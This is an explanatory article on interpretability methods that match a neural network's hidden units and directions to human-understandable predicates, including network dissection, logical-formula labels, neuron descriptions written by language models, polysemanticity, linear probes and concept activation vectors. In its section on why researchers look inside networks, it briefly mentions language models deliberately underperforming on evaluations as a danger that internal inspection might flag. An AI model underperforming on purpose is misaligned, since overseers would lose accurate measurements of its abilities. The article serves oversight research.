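# Explaining a neural network's classifications by matching its hidden features to human-understandable predicates

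## What would it take to explain a classification by a hidden feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "ski resort", "kitchen" or "bus station". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network computes many intermediate numbers to get from the photograph to the class. Some of these numbers rise and fall with conditions that people have words for, such as the presence of snow, and researchers use these correspondences to explain why the network returned the class it did. They do the same with networks that classify text.

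### What the network computes

The basic scheme is four decades old. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described networks of simple units arranged in layers. The units at the bottom hold the input (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel). A unit $j$ further up takes the outputs $y_i$ of the units that feed it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ji}$, and adds up the results:

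$$x_j = \sum_i y_i\, w_{ji}$$

It then passes this total through a fixed non-linear function, such as an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. In a classifier, the top layer has one unit per class, whose output is the score for that class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Training compares the scores with the correct answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

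The layers between a network's input and output are called "hidden". The training examples specify what the input and output units should do, but not what a hidden unit should respond to. Training determines that, and someone has to work it out afterwards, which is sometimes easy. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained one network to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was mirror-symmetric, and it solved the task with two hidden units. For each unit, the weights on either side of the midpoint were equal in size and opposite in sign. The inputs from a symmetric pattern therefore cancel and leave both units off, while any asymmetric pattern switches one of them on, which suppresses the output. Someone reading the weights can tell exactly what the hidden units respond to and what they do. Nobody can read a large image network this way, so people look for statistical correspondences instead.

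A unit is a single neuron or, in image networks, a channel, which is one small detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer (0.6 times this unit, minus 0.3 times that one, and so on), and it also produces one number per input. "Feature" covers both units and directions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) repeats a complaint that machine learning writers use "feature" sometimes for the internal state and sometimes for the thing the state stands for. It is safer to use "feature" only for the internal state and "predicate" for the condition in the world.

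### What makes a predicate natural

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of an input, such as "contains snow" or "is a question". Any way of dividing inputs into two groups would qualify, including a list of 4,000 photographs with nothing in common. "Contains snow" is a natural predicate because people had the condition before anyone examined the network, and they can check it on a new photograph without running the network. Without this requirement, explanations become empty. "The network returned 'ski resort' because the photograph is one of those on which unit 12 is active" may well be true, but the listener learns nothing about the photograph from it.

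Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, was willing to describe hidden units without natural predicates. For a network that stores family relationships, he proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active rather than claiming that its activity means a person is old. Each unit then divides everybody into two sets, and the question of whether the network understands "old" doesn't arise. But unlike a rule, a list can't be applied to a person who isn't on it. In the family-tree network that Rumelhart and his co-authors trained, some of the splits did coincide with rules. The network covered 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family, although the input had a separate unit for each person and included none of these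 facts. After training on 100 of the 104 relationships, the network also got the remaining four right.

Checking a predicate takes work. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that searching for a concept requires a rule for labelling inputs, and that researchers can only find concepts they have defined precisely enough to collect good data. A rule for "snow", for example, has to settle whether slush counts and whether a painting of the Alps does. A network may also divide its inputs in ways that people have no words for. They also mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape.

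### The 1980s

Researchers tried to label hidden units almost as soon as they could train them. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the best-known case, NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. It reads a window of seven letters and classifies the middle one by its sound, using 80 hidden units. After training it to 95% accuracy on 1,000 common words, Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded every hidden unit's activation for every letter. About a fifth of the units were highly active at any one time. A few had an obvious label, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. So Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the whole layer's activations for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the pairings by similarity. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Three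 networks trained from different random starting weights ended up with entirely different weights but produced nearly the same grouping, even though Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units in different networks that had the same function. These analyses covered only what the units responded to. The paper's damage experiments added random noise to all the weights at once, so they did not test what the vowel unit in particular contributed.

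### Why look inside at all

The practical motive is oversight. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered how a person could supervise a capable AI system. They noted that being cleverer than the system is not enough, because some bad outputs are easier to produce than to detect. For example, a program that writes novels could plagiarise an existing one. They suggested that more transparent systems might help, because an overseer could then evaluate the internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

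A classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Taylor and her co-authors retell a parable about a network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did remarkably well, but someone then noticed that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud. It was sorting the pictures by brightness. They add a similar story from Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified bugs on microscope slides with very high accuracy. The slides for different types of bug had been prepared on different days, and the classifier was relying on air bubbles whose size varied from day to day. A correct explanation of either classifier's answers would have exposed the fault, which testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have done.

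The case has since widened beyond classifiers. Sharkey and his co-authors argue that testing only inputs and outputs may miss dangerous behaviour in language models, such as deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. They think even shallow, purely correlational descriptions of internal features could flag something worth a closer look. That seems right for an alarm, where a false positive leads only to some extra checking, but an explanation has to meet a higher standard.

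### Match, use and reason

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "ski resort", and someone explains that it did so because it saw snow. In terms of features and predicates, this explanation contains three separate claims.

1. *Match*: some feature in the network is active when there is snow in the picture and inactive when there is none. This is a statistical association over many pictures.
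2. *Use*: the output depends on that feature. Change the activation, leave everything else alone, and the score for "ski resort" changes.
3. *Reason*: the presence of snow in this photograph is why the output came out as it did. Without the snow, the network would have returned something else.

Other fields also distinguish between match and use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they say that an internal state "represents" something. They ask whether the state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether later stages could process its format, and whether later stages do use it. A state can meet the first three criteria without being used. They also show that a match alone does little to settle what a state represents. Certain cells in the visual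 cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, so if representing something requires only correlation, the cell represents all three.

An error in a hidden feature can affect the classification only if later computation uses that feature. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. For example, a computation might check whether two faces show the same expression. If both faces smile but someone sets the internal variable to "different", the output will be wrong in the way one would expect from that mistake. Similarly, if a snow feature activates on a picture of white sand and raises the score for "ski resort", the feature helps explain the misclassification.

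Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three kinds of causal question, which correspond closely to match, use and reason. The first is whether A correlates with B, the second is whether changing A changes B, and the third is whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Each question needs stronger evidence than the one before it, so an answer to an easier question does not justify an answer to a harder one. They find that researchers often report correlations in language that only evidence from an intervention or about the individual case could justify.

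### A network small enough to check

A toy example shows how a perfect match can coexist with no use at all. It comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and returns their sum. It has three hidden units, here lettered A, B and C, and no non-linear function:

$$A = i + j, \qquad B = i + j + k, \qquad C = k$$

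$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot A + 1 \cdot B + 0 \cdot C$$

For the input (2, 3, 4), the units have the values 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Unit A encodes $i + j$ without error on every possible input, so a probe (a small model trained to predict a quantity from the activations) would get a perfect score on it. But the output weight on A is zero, so the output stays 9 even if A is changed to 0 or 1,000.

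A can appear to affect the output because $i + j$ does. Changing the input from (2, 3, 4) to (6, 3, 4) raises A from 5 to 9 and the output from 9 to 13. Whenever $i + j$ rises by some amount while $k$ stays fixed, A and the output both rise by that amount. An investigator who could vary only the inputs would find that A tracks $i + j$ perfectly and that $i + j$ affects the output, and would naturally conclude that the influence runs through A, when it runs through B. Correlating A with the output would not help either. If the three inputs are independent and every digit is equally likely, that correlation is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, even though A has no effect on the output.

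Intervening on the unit itself does settle the matter. Geiger et al. run the network on one input, save an activation, and paste it into a run on another input. Suppose we hypothesize that the network first adds $i$ and $j$, stores the result in unit A, and then adds $k$. On (4, 5, 6), A is 9. If the hypothesis is right, pasting that 9 into a run on (1, 2, 3) should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6.

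If we change the output weights from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), the output becomes A + C. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on every input, and its hidden units have the same activations. But setting A to zero on (2, 3, 4) now cuts the output from 9 to 4, while setting B to zero has no effect. No amount of recorded inputs, activations and outputs can distinguish the two networks, so we have to read the weights or intervene on the hidden units.

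A network can use a hidden feature without that feature being a reason for a particular classification. The rewired network becomes a classifier if we call the result "high" when the output is 9 or more and "low" otherwise. On (2, 3, 4) the output is 9, so the result is "high", but without A's contribution of 5 it would be "low". On (2, 3, 9) the output is 14, and without A's contribution it would be 9, which is still "high". The match is still perfect and the network still uses A, but the size of $i + j$ is not why this input came out "high", since the 9 in third place was enough. Conversely, in the original wiring $i + j$ is a reason for the result on (2, 3, 4), because the output would be 4 with $i$ and $j$ at zero, even though unit A plays no part in producing it.

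Something like the idle unit also occurs in trained networks. Geiger and his co-authors studied a version of the language model BERT that classifies pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. They looked for where the network encodes how the noun phrases in the two sentences relate. Probes could recover this relation from nearly all the locations tested, but swapping activations showed that only a few of them held it in a form that affected the answer.

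The claim about the reason is harder to test with a photograph than with three digits. Part of the test is easy, because a network can run on the same photograph twice, with one activation changed the second time. But while $i + j$ can go to zero with $k$ unchanged, removing snow from a photograph means replacing it with something else, such as grass, bare rock or a grey patch, and each replacement also changes the brightness and colours. Joshi and her co-authors make the same point about text, where nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without cases where only one of them changes.

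## How is a single unit matched to a predicate?

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can run the network on many inputs and look for what the ones that activate the unit most have in common. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could do roughly this by hand for the 80 hidden units of NETtalk. But an image network has thousands of units, and someone who looks at only five pictures per unit can easily see a pattern that the next hundred would not support. Researchers have therefore automated the comparison. Much of the later work has widened the range of possible labels from single words to logical formulas and whole sentences.

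### Network dissection

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes network dissection, a method that many later ones extend or compete with. The paper's main example is VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It classified 53.3% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Network dissection labels a unit as follows.

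1. Run the network on photographs that were not in its training data, and record the unit's activation at every position. In the last convolutional layer (the last layer whose units work position by position), each unit produces a grid of 14 × 14 numbers, which they stretch to the size of the photograph by interpolation.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all the photographs. The unit counts as "on" at those positions and "off" everywhere else.
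3. Mark the positions where each of 1,825 predicates is true, such as "airplane", "snow" or "head". This would take far too long by hand, so a second network does it, one that learned from photographs in which people had outlined the objects.
4. For each predicate, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the two sets of positions overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions where the unit is on and the predicate is true}}{\text{positions where the unit is on, the predicate is true, or both}}$$

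5. Take the predicate with the highest IoU as the unit's label, and leave the unit out of the count if that IoU is below 4%.

The 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and many of these labels went to more than one unit. "Object part" is a loose category, since 1,340 of the 1,452 candidate parts are the top, bottom, left or right half of one of 335 kinds of object. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts (25), so most of the object detectors seem to form late in the network.

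Unit 150 got the label "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. Nobody had marked airplanes in the training data. Five of the 365 scene classes were related to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs of these places don't always show a plane. Bau and his co-authors then tested the label on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs sorted by object, in which two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes. They classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it was above 23.4. This simple rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else. This is better evidence for the label than the IoU, because the photographs came from a different source and the correct answers did not depend on the second network.

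### What an IoU of 4% allows

It may seem odd that a unit with an IoU of 9% can be a decent airplane detector, or that 4% is enough for a label at all. Some arithmetic helps. Suppose there are 100,000 positions in total, so that the unit is on at 1,000 of them, and that the predicate is true at 4,000. If 200 positions are in both sets, the IoU is

$$\frac{200}{1{,}000 + 4{,}000 - 200} = \frac{200}{4{,}800} \approx 4.2\%$$

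and the unit gets its label. But the predicate is false at 800 of the 1,000 positions where the unit is on, and the unit is off at 3,800 of the 4,000 positions where the predicate is true. The match is still well above coincidence. If the two had nothing to do with each other, we would expect about 40 shared positions and an IoU of 0.8%. So a label that barely passes tells us that the unit favours the predicate, which is a long way from detecting it.

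A unit can also get a low score while making no false alarms. If the predicate is true at 20% of positions, as "wall" might be in a set of indoor scenes, then a unit that is on at 1% of positions can't score above 5%, even if every one of those positions shows a wall. In general, if the unit is on at a fraction $a$ of positions and the predicate is true at a fraction $c$, then

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}$$

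With $a$ fixed at 1%, no unit can reach the 4% cut-off for a predicate that covers more than 25% or less than 0.04% of all positions. A unit that scores 4.2% could therefore be wrong four times out of five, while one that scores 5% could be right every time.

Rare predicates have the opposite problem. The threshold forces unit 150 to be on at 1% of positions, even if airplanes cover less than that. If airplanes covered 0.2% of positions (a made-up figure), the highest possible score would be 20%, and a score of 9% would mean that the unit was on for about half of the airplane area. The second network also makes errors. Its outlines of objects have a mean IoU of only 23.4% on the dataset that Bau and his co-authors used as their reference, so even a unit that located objects perfectly would lose points.

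### Labels as logical formulas

A method that picks the best word from a list will pick one even if none fits. Network dissection labels one unit in another scene classifier, ResNet-18, as a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of only 0.05. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels to combine several predicates with AND, OR and NOT. This showed that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, such as pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but not to football fields. With a formula of ten predicates, the IoU rose to 0.17.

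With 1,105 predicates, there are about 12 billion formulas of three predicates each, too many to try. Beam search tests only some of them. It scores each predicate alone, keeps the best ten, extends each of these with every other predicate, keeps the best ten results, and repeats. For unit 483, the search started from "water" (0.14), moved to "water OR river" (0.15) and then to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" (0.16). The unit seems to respond to water that isn't blue, which no single predicate on the list could express.

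Averaged over all 512 units, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one predicate to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was inevitable, because the best formula of up to ten predicates can't score lower than the best single predicate. A better test is whether the formulas make sense. Mu and Andreas examined 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Some of the meaningful combinations joined words with unrelated definitions. One unit had the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that it responded to vertical rails, which the dataset had no word for.

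Beam search can miss the best formula because it never revisits its early choices. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) makes an exact search possible by ruling out most formulas without scoring them. The paper compares this search with beam search on three image networks, using a dataset whose predicates often overlap. Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in the third. The missed formulas scored only slightly higher. For the affected units in ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.077 with the exact search and 0.073 with beam search. In most of these cases, though, the better formula used different predicates. Many formulas evidently score almost as well as the best one, which is a reason not to read too much into its exact wording.

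Sometimes two formulas get exactly the same score. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so the formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" scores the same without suggesting that the unit ignores them.

The approach also works for text, where a predicate is true or false of the whole input rather than of a position in it. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The predicates were mostly of the form "the first sentence contains the word *man*". One unit's label was roughly that the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't. They couldn't say what another unit did, although its IoU of 0.586 was several times higher than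 most. Its formula required the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to contain none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which must be true of most sentence pairs. If a formula is true of every input, its IoU is the share of inputs on which the unit is on, so a unit that is on most of the time will score well with almost any formula that is true of most inputs.

### Labels from a hierarchy of two million classes

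Another way to get better labels is to start from a much longer list. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, took theirs from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Concept induction is a technique from formal logic. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and some background knowledge, and searches for a description that fits all of the positives and none of the negatives, or comes as close as possible. Here the positives are pictures that activate the unit strongly, the negatives are pictures that activate it weakly or not at all, and the background knowledge consists of the hierarchy plus a list of the objects in each picture. No outlines are necessary. A description's score is its coverage:

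$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{positives that fit} + \text{negatives that do not fit}}{\text{all examples}}$$

This first version kept the 50 best descriptions for each unit. For unit 5 of a network that distinguishes ten kinds of scene, these were reduced to 15 words, including "table", "floor", "window", "ceiling", "chair" and "lamp". A person would probably say "furnished room", but the objects listed for each picture don't include rooms.

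Dalal, Rayan and colleagues later tightened the procedure in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They required positives to reach at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation and negatives to stay below 20%, and they kept only the top description. Fifty of the 64 units in the layer responded to at least one picture and got a label. Every label had a coverage of at least 0.96, but this means little because there are usually far more negatives than positives, and a description that fits no picture gets every negative right. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, for example, such a description would have a coverage of 0.995.

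They then checked each label by collecting new pictures with Google's image search and measuring how many of them activated the unit to more than 80% of its maximum. They counted 20 of the 50 labels as confirmed. For the unit labelled "cross walk", 88.7% of the new crosswalk pictures passed this threshold, against 28.9% of other pictures. For "paper towels, jar", none did, although the label had a coverage of 0.999. The "building" unit passed the threshold on 89.0% of building pictures but also on 72.3% of other pictures, so its high activation is only weak evidence that a picture shows a building. The image search also returned some wrong pictures. In the first study, a search for "edifice" returned photographs of a watch with that name.

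### Ranking instead of overlap

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) replaced the IoU with a score that needs neither outlines nor a threshold. Its method, INVERT, treats the unit as a detector and looks for the predicate it detects best. The score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen picture for which the predicate is true activates the unit more than a randomly chosen picture for which it is false. If a unit's activations are 5 and 3 on two pictures with snow, and 4 and 1 on two without, the picture with snow has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A unit unrelated to snow would get about 0.5. A standard statistical test checks whether the difference from 0.5 could be due to chance, which is useful when comparing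 so many labels.

INVERT also allows formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Without a limit on how narrow a label can be, it tends to choose very narrow ones, because a single class with few pictures usually has the highest AUC. Bykov and his co-authors therefore let the user set a minimum share of pictures that the label must cover. A higher minimum gives broader labels with a lower AUC, but longer formulas recover some of the lost AUC.

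Nobody knows the correct label for a hidden unit, so INVERT was tested on output units, whose meaning the training task fixes. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT recovered the right class for 73% to 87% of the output units, and network dissection for only about 19%. This comparison puts network dissection at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the output units give one number per picture, with no positions to compare, and the outlines were just rectangles around the objects. On two networks whose output units do work position by position, the methods were about equally good (98.8% against 95.1% on one, and 95.2% for both on the other). INVERT's main advantage is probably that it works on units and datasets that don't provide the data network dissection needs.

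### Labels written by a language model

All these methods need a list of predicates and a dataset that records where each is true. For text, such a list would have to cover everything people write about. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had a language model write the labels instead. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 units of this kind in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises the procedure:

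1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of text that activate the unit strongly. Each is 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It reads the description and some new text, and predicts the unit's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

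The score is based on the idea that a good description should let someone who has never seen the unit predict its behaviour. Most descriptions failed this test. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and it was lower in deeper layers. Only about 1,000 units, or one in 300, reached 0.8. OpenAI, where the work was done, said that most of these well-explained units were not very interesting. It also pointed out that the descriptions cover what a unit responds to, but not how the network uses it. For example, a unit that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

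The second step depends on the simulator as well as the description. If the same model writes and reads the description, the same misunderstanding can affect both steps and the score will still be high. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applied the approach to image networks, therefore recommends using two different models. A description can also score well and still be wrong about many inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether units responded to all and only the text that their descriptions picked out, and found high error rates even for GPT-4's most confident descriptions.

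### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units have no single good label. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic, by analogy with words that have several meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a network has more things to represent than it has units, so some units have to represent several. People see no relation between the things that activate a polysemantic unit, but those things may share a property for which there is no word.

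Network dissection hides a unit's other meanings because it keeps only the best-scoring label. Suppose that cat faces and car fronts each cover 1% of positions and never overlap, and that a unit is on at 1% of positions, half of them on cats and half on cars. Each predicate has an IoU of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The unit gets whichever label scores slightly higher, and that score would be one of the best in the network even though the label leaves out half of the unit's behaviour. The logical formula "cat face OR car front" does better, with an IoU of 50%. But OR can either list the separate meanings of a polysemantic unit or stand in for a missing word, as in the label for vertical rails. Mu and Andreas couldn't distinguish these uses by score, so they had to look at the pictures.

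A one-sentence description written by a language model can leave out just as much of what a unit responds to. Suppose that, out of ten tokens, a unit is equally active on two, the word "snow" and a semicolon, and inactive on the rest. If the description mentions only snow, the simulator predicts activity on one token. The correlation is then 0.67, which would be a very good score for a unit in GPT-2 XL. If the test text contains no semicolons, the score is 1. The problem also arises in practice. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting units into more specific parts, reports an automatic interpretability score of 0.93 for a unit in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

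One remedy is to sort the text before labelling it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate a unit, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group separately. In data from Bills and his co-authors, one unit in GPT-2 XL is marked as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

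To test the labels, PRISM's developers generated new text for each one and measured how well the unit's activation separated that text from ordinary text. The best of the five labels had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from GPT-4. This comparison favors PRISM because it has five attempts. When the developers gave each unit five labels that belonged to other units, the best of those still reached 0.65. PRISM's own five labels also averaged 0.65, so a typical one is about as good as a single label from GPT-4, but the set usually contains one that fits much better.

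*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary between units. A language model first writes several broad descriptions of a unit, then splits them into single conditions such as "is active on the symbol #". A clustering step groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. The language model then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, and after each round it receives the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the true activations. The paper applies this method to 200 frequently active units in each of several layers of three language models. On average, it found about five meanings per unit in Llama-3.1-8B, and between two and two and a half in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

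These scores can't be compared with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL because the models, the choice of units and the simulator all differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that such choices account for most of the variation in scores of this kind. The scores also don't show that several labels predict a unit better than one, because the experiment's baseline was the same method without the rewriting.

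The number of meanings a unit appears to have also depends partly on how the method groups them. An older method had labelled one unit in Llama as responding to the names of certain American cities, many of them in the context of a university. NeuronScope gave it three labels: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and wider versions of one predicate. In the first draft, another unit was labelled as responding to words like "calculate" and "compute". Its final list has six labels. At least two are about the start of a comment in program code, and none mentions calculation.

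Polysemanticity is now a somewhat weaker reason to give up on single units. For several years, it led many researchers to look for better directions in the layer as a whole. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared units in language models with the features from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to reconstruct a layer's activations using a few directions from a large set. The units were just as sparse a basis, so describing the model's computation takes no more units than autoencoder features. The paper then traced how individual units contribute to an output without splitting them up first.

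## How is a predicate matched to a direction across many units?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains why single units describe some parts of a network well but shouldn't be expected to describe others. In a layer where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately, a predicate may well line up with a single unit. Arora and colleagues compared units of this kind with autoencoder features. But a language model also has a residual stream, a running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. Nothing in the stream acts on the numbers one at a time, so a weighted combination of them could represent a predicate as easily as a single number could.

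### Why one unit may not be enough

A predicate can sometimes be read exactly from a layer's units together but not from any one of them. For example, let $s$ be 1 if a picture contains snow and 0 if it doesn't, let $d$ be the same for dogs, and suppose a layer has two units, $A = s + d$ and $B = s - d$.

| Picture | A | B | 0.5A + 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| snow only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
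| dog only | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Unit A has the same activation for a picture with only snow as for one with only a dog, and unit B has the same activation for a picture with both as for one with neither. Combining the two units along the direction (0.5, 0.5) gives the right answer every time.

This example has as many units as predicates. Under the superposition hypothesis, real networks represent more features than they have units. If so, the directions can't all be at right angles and have to interfere a little. For example, if water adds 1 to unit A and nothing to unit B, a picture with only water in it scores 0.5 on the snow direction. The interference does little harm if the directions are nearly at right angles and few of the predicates are true at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis, since units can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every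 feature. Not every predicate corresponds to a direction, since researchers have also found representations that are curved or spread over several interacting parts of a layer.

For image networks, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) matches a predicate to a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer, whereas network dissection uses only the single best channel. Fong and Vedaldi also tried combinations of only a few channels. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses both versions as baselines and follows *Net2Vec*'s recommendation of 16 channels for objects, out of the hundreds in a typical layer.

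### Linear probes

The most common way to find a direction is to train a probe. The researcher runs the network on inputs for which the predicate's truth is known, records the layer's activations $h$ for each, and trains a small classifier to predict the predicate from them. The network itself doesn't change. A linear probe has one weight per unit, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$. It estimates the probability that the predicate is true as

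$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}, \qquad w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for inputs with the predicate and low for the rest. The direction is $w$, and accuracy on new inputs measures how well it matches the predicate.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what it is compared with. Possible baselines include always guessing the most common answer, probing a simpler representation of the input, and probing a network with random weights, which often does surprisingly well.

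The probe may also have learned the answers itself instead of reading them off the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this, which Belinkov describes. They give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with the language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

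$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the predicate} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels (made-up figures) provides less evidence about the network than one that scores 94% and 70%. The second probe has higher selectivity, meaning a larger gap between the two scores. Linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more complex ones. Some researchers still prefer complex probes because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how much information a layer contains. For explanations, a linear probe has the advantage of yielding a direction that other methods can use.

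Even a selective probe shows only that a predicate matches a direction, not that the network uses the predicate. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the network and the probe separately, and the probe's training makes no reference to the network's task. In one experiment he describes, he and two colleagues trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not have helped with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

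### Differences of means and concept activation vectors

A direction can also be found without training anything. Average the activations over the inputs with the predicate, average them over the inputs without it, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+} \sum_{x \text{ with}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-} \sum_{x \text{ without}} h(x)$$

This difference of means can point in a different direction from a probe's weights. Suppose that unit 1 is $s + n$ and unit 2 is $n$, where $s$ is again 1 for snow and $n$ is an unrelated fluctuation, such as the overall contrast, that averages zero. Snow raises unit 1 by 1 on average and doesn't change unit 2, so the difference of means is (1, 0). But the best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting unit 2 removes the fluctuation and leaves exactly $s$. The probe's direction is therefore better for detecting snow, but it describes snow's effect on the layer less accurately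 than the difference of means, because it gives weight to a unit that snow doesn't affect.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the term concept activation vector (CAV) for a direction found from a set of examples. To get a CAV for stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets, and took the vector at right angles to the boundary. The original CAV is therefore the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length 1. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and in some cases 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

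Later work often uses the difference of means instead. *ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that matter to a class, does so on the grounds that this direction is more robust to disturbances than a classifier's. A variant called FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of the negatives. A line of algebra shows that this gives the same direction, only shorter:

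$$\mu_+ - \frac{n_+\mu_+ + n_-\mu_-}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{n_-}{n_+ + n_-}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The choice of method may not matter much in practice, since *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) found that the different methods gave very similar directions.

To check a CAV, one can sort new pictures by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and her co-authors sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were all pinstripes. The direction evidently reflected suits and ties, along with whatever else the example pictures shared. They also suggest training a CAV against related predicates instead of random pictures, for example stripes against dots and mesh. The resulting direction captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures and leaves out much of what all textures share.

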